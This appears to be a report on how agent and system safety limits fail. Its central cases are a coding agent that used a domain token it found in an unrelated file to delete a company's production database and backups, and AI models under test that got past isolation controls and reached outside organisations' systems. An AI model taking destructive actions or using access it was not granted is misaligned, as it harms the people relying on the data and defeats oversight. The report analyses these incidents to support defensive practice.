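The proven-boundary approach handles the problem most rigorously, because if any permitted state has no recovery, the proof fails before the system runs. But a proof for one power plant would have missed the cascade, because the danger came from the other plants' responses. Albustami and Taha propose a calculation for the whole grid that predicts whether one trip will cause another before the voltage controls can respond. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid, it flagged every event that led to a second trip within the relays' response time. Operators often lack the relay settings it needs, although it can flag plants where the data are insufficient.

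Hazard analysts can find harmful stops by treating "stop" like any other command and asking when it would be unsafe. They could naturally have asked this about Cruise's pull-over, but they would still have had to imagine a person under the car.

Least privilege is the weakest answer because it concentrates on what an agent must not do. An expiring password works well for an agent that reads documents, but it is a poor limit on one that is halfway through a migration. Letting permissions expire only between steps can fix this, though it leaves a compromised agent with access for a little longer.

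Given time, people can recognise that a planned stop no longer fits the situation. The ENTSO-E panel concluded that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds before the collapse. Human judgement is better suited to a robotaxi that has already stopped, because waiting a minute for someone to look at the camera images does little harm.

An AI supervisor that can only approve or block actions may itself cause harm by approving the first half of a change and blocking the second. It needs to judge the whole plan, including the recovery steps, before the first irreversible action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reviews recovery systems for agents, but these are recent, and the evidence for them comes from experiments and prototypes. One of them works only if the compensating actions exist and succeed. A more demanding test would interrupt agents at random points in realistic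 tasks and count how often the result was safe to leave overnight.

Accident reports can't show how often protective stops do harm, because investigators mostly study the ones that went wrong. The Iberian panel recommended that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal operation as well. Companies that run software agents could do the same whenever a monitor halts an agent, and record the state the agent left behind.

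## Do enforced limits match the intended ones?

A company can choose the right limit for every phase of an operation and still run a system that enforces a different one. Someone has to turn the limit into passwords, settings and code, and can make a mistake in any of them. The examples below are invented, but all four causes are common.

| Cause | Limit on paper | What the system enforces |
|---|---|---|
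| A credential is broader than its label | The "heating" token changes setpoints | The token also opens the door locks |
| A check is out of date | The agent may delete storage that nothing uses | The agent deletes storage that came into use after the check |
| Staff mistake an instruction for a barrier | "Never touch the customer database" | Nothing blocks the command |
| Staff widen a limit to get work done | At most 40 grams of chlorine a minute | At most 60 grams, since last summer's drought |

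These gaps can last for months, because the loop works normally until a controller tries something that the intended limit would have blocked.

Engineers who favour proven boundaries or least privilege rely on enforced limits because these hold whatever the controller does, and Noyan expects withholding credentials to lose none of its effectiveness as agents become more capable. Supporters of human or AI supervision can reply that this guarantee covers only the limit the software enforces, so someone still has to watch for actions that the limit was meant to block but allows. The two sides disagree about whether such gaps are errors that engineers can find and fix, or so common that designers should assume some always remain.

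### The token for managing domains

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and customers. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* gives 24 April 2026 as the date on which a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, this happened:

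1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which PocketOS uses for testing.
2. It came across a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
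4. It sent Railway a single deletion request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume contained the production database and its backups, so PocketOS lost both. The deletion took nine seconds.

Crane writes that nothing had warned him the token could delete volumes. The latest backup he could recover was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and he spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

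When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation fits the events, although a model's later explanation is not a reliable record of how it chose an action.

### Railway's account

Railway confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The company's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from the founder's on other points.

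| Question | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Could PocketOS have used a narrower token? | No, every token has full permissions | Yes, but the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious |
| What happened to the backups? | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they went with it | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere |
| Did PocketOS get its data back? | Railway could not say after more than 30 hours | Yes, all of it |

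The last difference is mostly due to timing, since Crane wrote before Railway recovered the data. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* also reports the recovery.

Both sides may be partly right about tokens. Railway lists tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and says customers can restrict project tokens to one environment. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind. But these levels restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows. Railway describes finer permissions only for outside applications that act for a user. Even if PocketOS had managed its production domains with a token restricted to the production environment, that token might still have been able to delete the production volume.

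Railway already had a safeguard that would have prevented the permanent loss of a volume. It waited 48 hours before erasing a volume deleted through the dashboard, the web page for managing projects, but immediately erased one deleted through the API, the interface that programs use. Another customer had lost a volume through the API on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread, a Railway employee told that customer the deletion was permanent and the 48-hour window in the company's documentation applied only to the dashboard. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the window to the API and delayed the deletion of backups too.

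The delay also confused one customer, meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, who saw deleted volumes still on the list, concluded that the command had failed and kept repeating it. An agent that made the same mistake might look for a more powerful command, so the system should show clearly that a delayed deletion is pending.

### Instructions to the model

Crane says PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and he concludes that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". A system prompt is the standing instructions a language model receives before it starts work. Techzine draws the same conclusion about security rules in prompts and configurations.

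The agent afterwards quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume is not a git command, so a gateway that enforced the rule as written would have allowed the deletion. In its explanation, the agent interpreted the rule as covering any destructive action, which is surely what the rule's author meant.

A gateway can therefore enforce a rule every time, but only in the cases the rule describes. Instructions are more flexible because a model can apply them to cases their author never listed, but nothing makes it do so. PocketOS needed an enforced rule about deleting storage, and its instruction about git may have made the missing rule harder to notice.

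Software that enforces limits can also be faulty. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which Cursor's agent deleted files and stopped processes after a user had told it not to run anything. A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how Cursor enforced Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan.

### Where the deletion could have stopped

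Each of the five views offers a way to prevent the loss, but at different steps in Crane's account.

| View | Step | Protection | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Before step 1 | Someone asks when deleting a volume would be unsafe, and keeps a backup elsewhere | Knowing how the API handles deletions and backups |
| Least privilege | 3 | The token can change only domains, or the agent cannot read the file that contains it | The token's real permissions, not its label |
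| AI supervision | 2 to 4 | A second model blocks a deletion that nobody requested | The second model not making the same guess about staging |
| Human decision | 4 | A person confirms the deletion through a separate channel | A prompt that says the volume holds production data |
| Proven boundary | 4 | The hosting service refuses any request that would erase the last copy | Every route to deletion passing through the check |

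Least privilege would have been the most direct safeguard, but PocketOS thought its token was suitable for a narrow task. The case also qualifies Noyan's argument, because withholding a credential from an agent does not help if the agent can read the file where someone else left it. PocketOS presumably never meant the agent to have the token, but the agent found it anyway.

Human approval might also have failed. The deletion request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, from which a hurried developer wouldn't have known that the volume held production data. Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete, such as typing the volume's name or replying to a text message. A legal commentary on Mondaq recommends human approval for every irreversible action, though it wrongly describes the deletion command as unauthenticated. Railway's system did check the token,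 which was valid but had too much authority.

The 48-hour delay is probably the best single remedy for this kind of accident, because it helps no matter what caused the mistake. It works like the seven-day holding area for deleted files. PocketOS's service would still have gone down, but someone could have restored the volume within minutes of noticing.

### A check that went out of date

In October 2025 an automated system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing over the internet, caused a major outage by acting on a check that was no longer valid. No AI model was involved. The system manages entries in the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to turn a service's name into internet addresses. The affected entries were for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on.

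According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program, the planner, regularly writes a new plan listing which machines each name should lead to. Three others, the enactors, independently put these plans into effect. Before starting, an enactor checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. The sequence below follows AWS's account, with invented plan numbers:

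1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99, the one in use. It starts updating the entries but runs into unusually long delays.
2. The planner keeps writing new plans. Enactor B takes plan 140 and quickly applies it to every entry.
3. B starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 140.
4. A reaches DynamoDB's main entry for the region and replaces plan 140 with plan 100.
5. The clean-up deletes plan 100, which removes every address from that entry.

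Programs could no longer find DynamoDB in that region. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any enactor from applying another plan, so staff had to repair it by hand. They identified the source after 50 minutes and restored the DNS entries after about two and a half hours. Knock-on failures in other services continued for roughly another 12 hours.

A's check was correct when A made it, but by the time A acted, the same check would have given the opposite answer. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Earlier permission is a reason to act only if nothing relevant has changed since the check.

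The usual remedy is to make the check and the action a single step that nothing can interrupt, such as "replace the current plan only if it is older than this one". AWS already applied each update as a single step, so that two enactors could not mix their plans in one entry, but it compared the plans' ages before that step. A rule against deleting any plan in use would also have helped, because DynamoDB's entry would then have kept the addresses in plan 100, which were out of date but probably better than none.

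The same error can happen when an agent waits for approval. Shajari's gateway rechecks an order's version number just before sending it, which catches changes to the agent's limits but not changes to the thing the agent acts on. Suppose that at 10:00 a person approves deleting a volume because no service uses it, a service starts using it at 10:20, and the agent deletes it at 10:40. To prevent this, the hosting service would have to check again, at the moment of deletion, that the volume is unused.

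Limits can also become stricter than anyone intended. During the outage, AWS's support site blocked legitimate users because a system that supplies account data was returning invalid responses. AWS had designed the site to bypass that system if requests to it failed, but had not allowed for responses that looked successful but were wrong.

AWS switched off the planner and enactors worldwide. It promised to fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans before switching them on again.

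### AI models that left their test environments

In 2026 several organisations disclosed that AI models under test had reached outside systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models had been told they had no internet access, but they did. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During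 Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a similar disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October during a test involving Trajectory Labs, in which the agents accessed no private data.

### Permissions in companies that use agents

A January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, suggests that many companies have similar gaps and don't know it. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 57 percent were moderately or highly confident that their agents' access was appropriate, yet most respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. Agents used shared or generic accounts at 43 percent of organisations and could work under a person's identity at 31 percent. Both practices make it hard to compare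 an agent's permissions with its actions, because the logs don't show which actions were the agent's.

Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports a wider gap, based on a survey by the security company and the research firm Enterprise Management Associates. In the survey, 94 percent of security and IT leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 percent gave agents least-privilege access. Only 34 percent checked an agent's authorisation when it tried to act, the check that was missing at AWS. Companies had paused or abandoned 31 percent of their agent pilots, and many of those agents still had working credentials.

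Other security companies report similar problems:

- Delinea found that 76 percent of employees had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026). Nearly every organisation in that survey had a formal policy on what data these tools could access.
- 1Password found that agents reached data beyond what anyone had approved at about four in ten large US firms, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026).
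- Only 49 percent of organisations can audit every action their agents take, while 70 percent let agents act without human sign-off, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*.

These companies sell products for managing access, so they benefit from alarming results. The surveys also record what staff believe about their systems, and staff may often be wrong about permissions, as Crane was about his token. The surveys are good evidence that confidence and practice differ, but weak evidence of how many agents hold excessive permissions or how excessive those permissions are.

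*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), a user study, gives some independent support. It found that people still grant agents too much access and become less willing to grant permissions after an agent makes mistakes. If companies behave the same way, they will tend to correct permissions only after an incident.

### Ways to find the mismatch

The most direct way to test a limit is to attempt a forbidden action with the agent's own credential on something worthless. PocketOS could have created an empty volume and tried to delete it with the domain token. The deletion would have succeeded, and PocketOS would have learned the token's real scope within minutes. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before its tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Outside testers can also find gaps. Two AI safety non-profits, METR and Redwood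 Research, found several in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its models but had not verified the company's fixes, as The Straits Times reports in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

Attempting forbidden actions gives better evidence than the other methods described here, because a successful attempt proves that the limit has failed. A blocked attempt proves much less, because the tester may have tried the dashboard when the gap was in the API.

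Companies can also use an agent's logs to **compare the permissions it holds with those it uses**. If an agent has 40 permissions and used only three in the past 90 days, someone should check whether it still needs the other 37. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a study by the software company Syskit in which only 43 percent of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review.

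Removing every unused permission would be a mistake, especially in physical systems. If emergencies that require a particular command occur at random about once a year, the chance of seeing none in 90 days is

e^(−90/365) ≈ 78 percent

A reviewer who relied only on the logs would usually remove the permission for that command. The logs also omit credentials that an agent could reach but has not used, such as the token in PocketOS's file, so a review should include a search of everything the agent can read.

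**Expiry** removes forgotten permissions. In Delinea's survey, 42 percent of security and IT leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Railway describes the token in the PocketOS case as long-lived. A token that lapsed after an hour would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. But expiry doesn't narrow a credential while it is valid, and revoking a credential may not end a session that is already open. Expiry can also cause failures. One administrator told 1Password that a major outage began when an agent was using an expired credential that nobody was tracking.

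Users also need a way to withdraw permissions early. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents. Most of the commercial agents let users change permissions they had granted, but few of the research systems did.

**Change control** means recording who changed a limit, why and until when, and testing the limit again afterwards. It is the best protection against temporary exceptions that become permanent, like the higher chlorine limit in the drought example. The evidence for it comes mainly from accidents in which it was missing, such as Knight Capital's, where nobody had to check that new code had reached all eight servers. Such accidents show that unchecked changes can be disastrous, but not how many a formal procedure would catch. Staff may even work around a procedure because it is slow.

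Researchers could measure how much these practices help by running a randomised trial on companies' agents, but it would have to be large. If 2 percent of agents a year do something seriously outside their intended limits, and a practice halves that rate, the trial would need about 2,300 agents in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Planting faults would be cheaper. A company could give its agents 100 excessive permissions that reach only dummy databases and empty volumes, then see how many each practice finds and how quickly. It should also count the legitimate tasks that each practice interrupts, because staff who lose access they need will probably ask for a broader credential next time.
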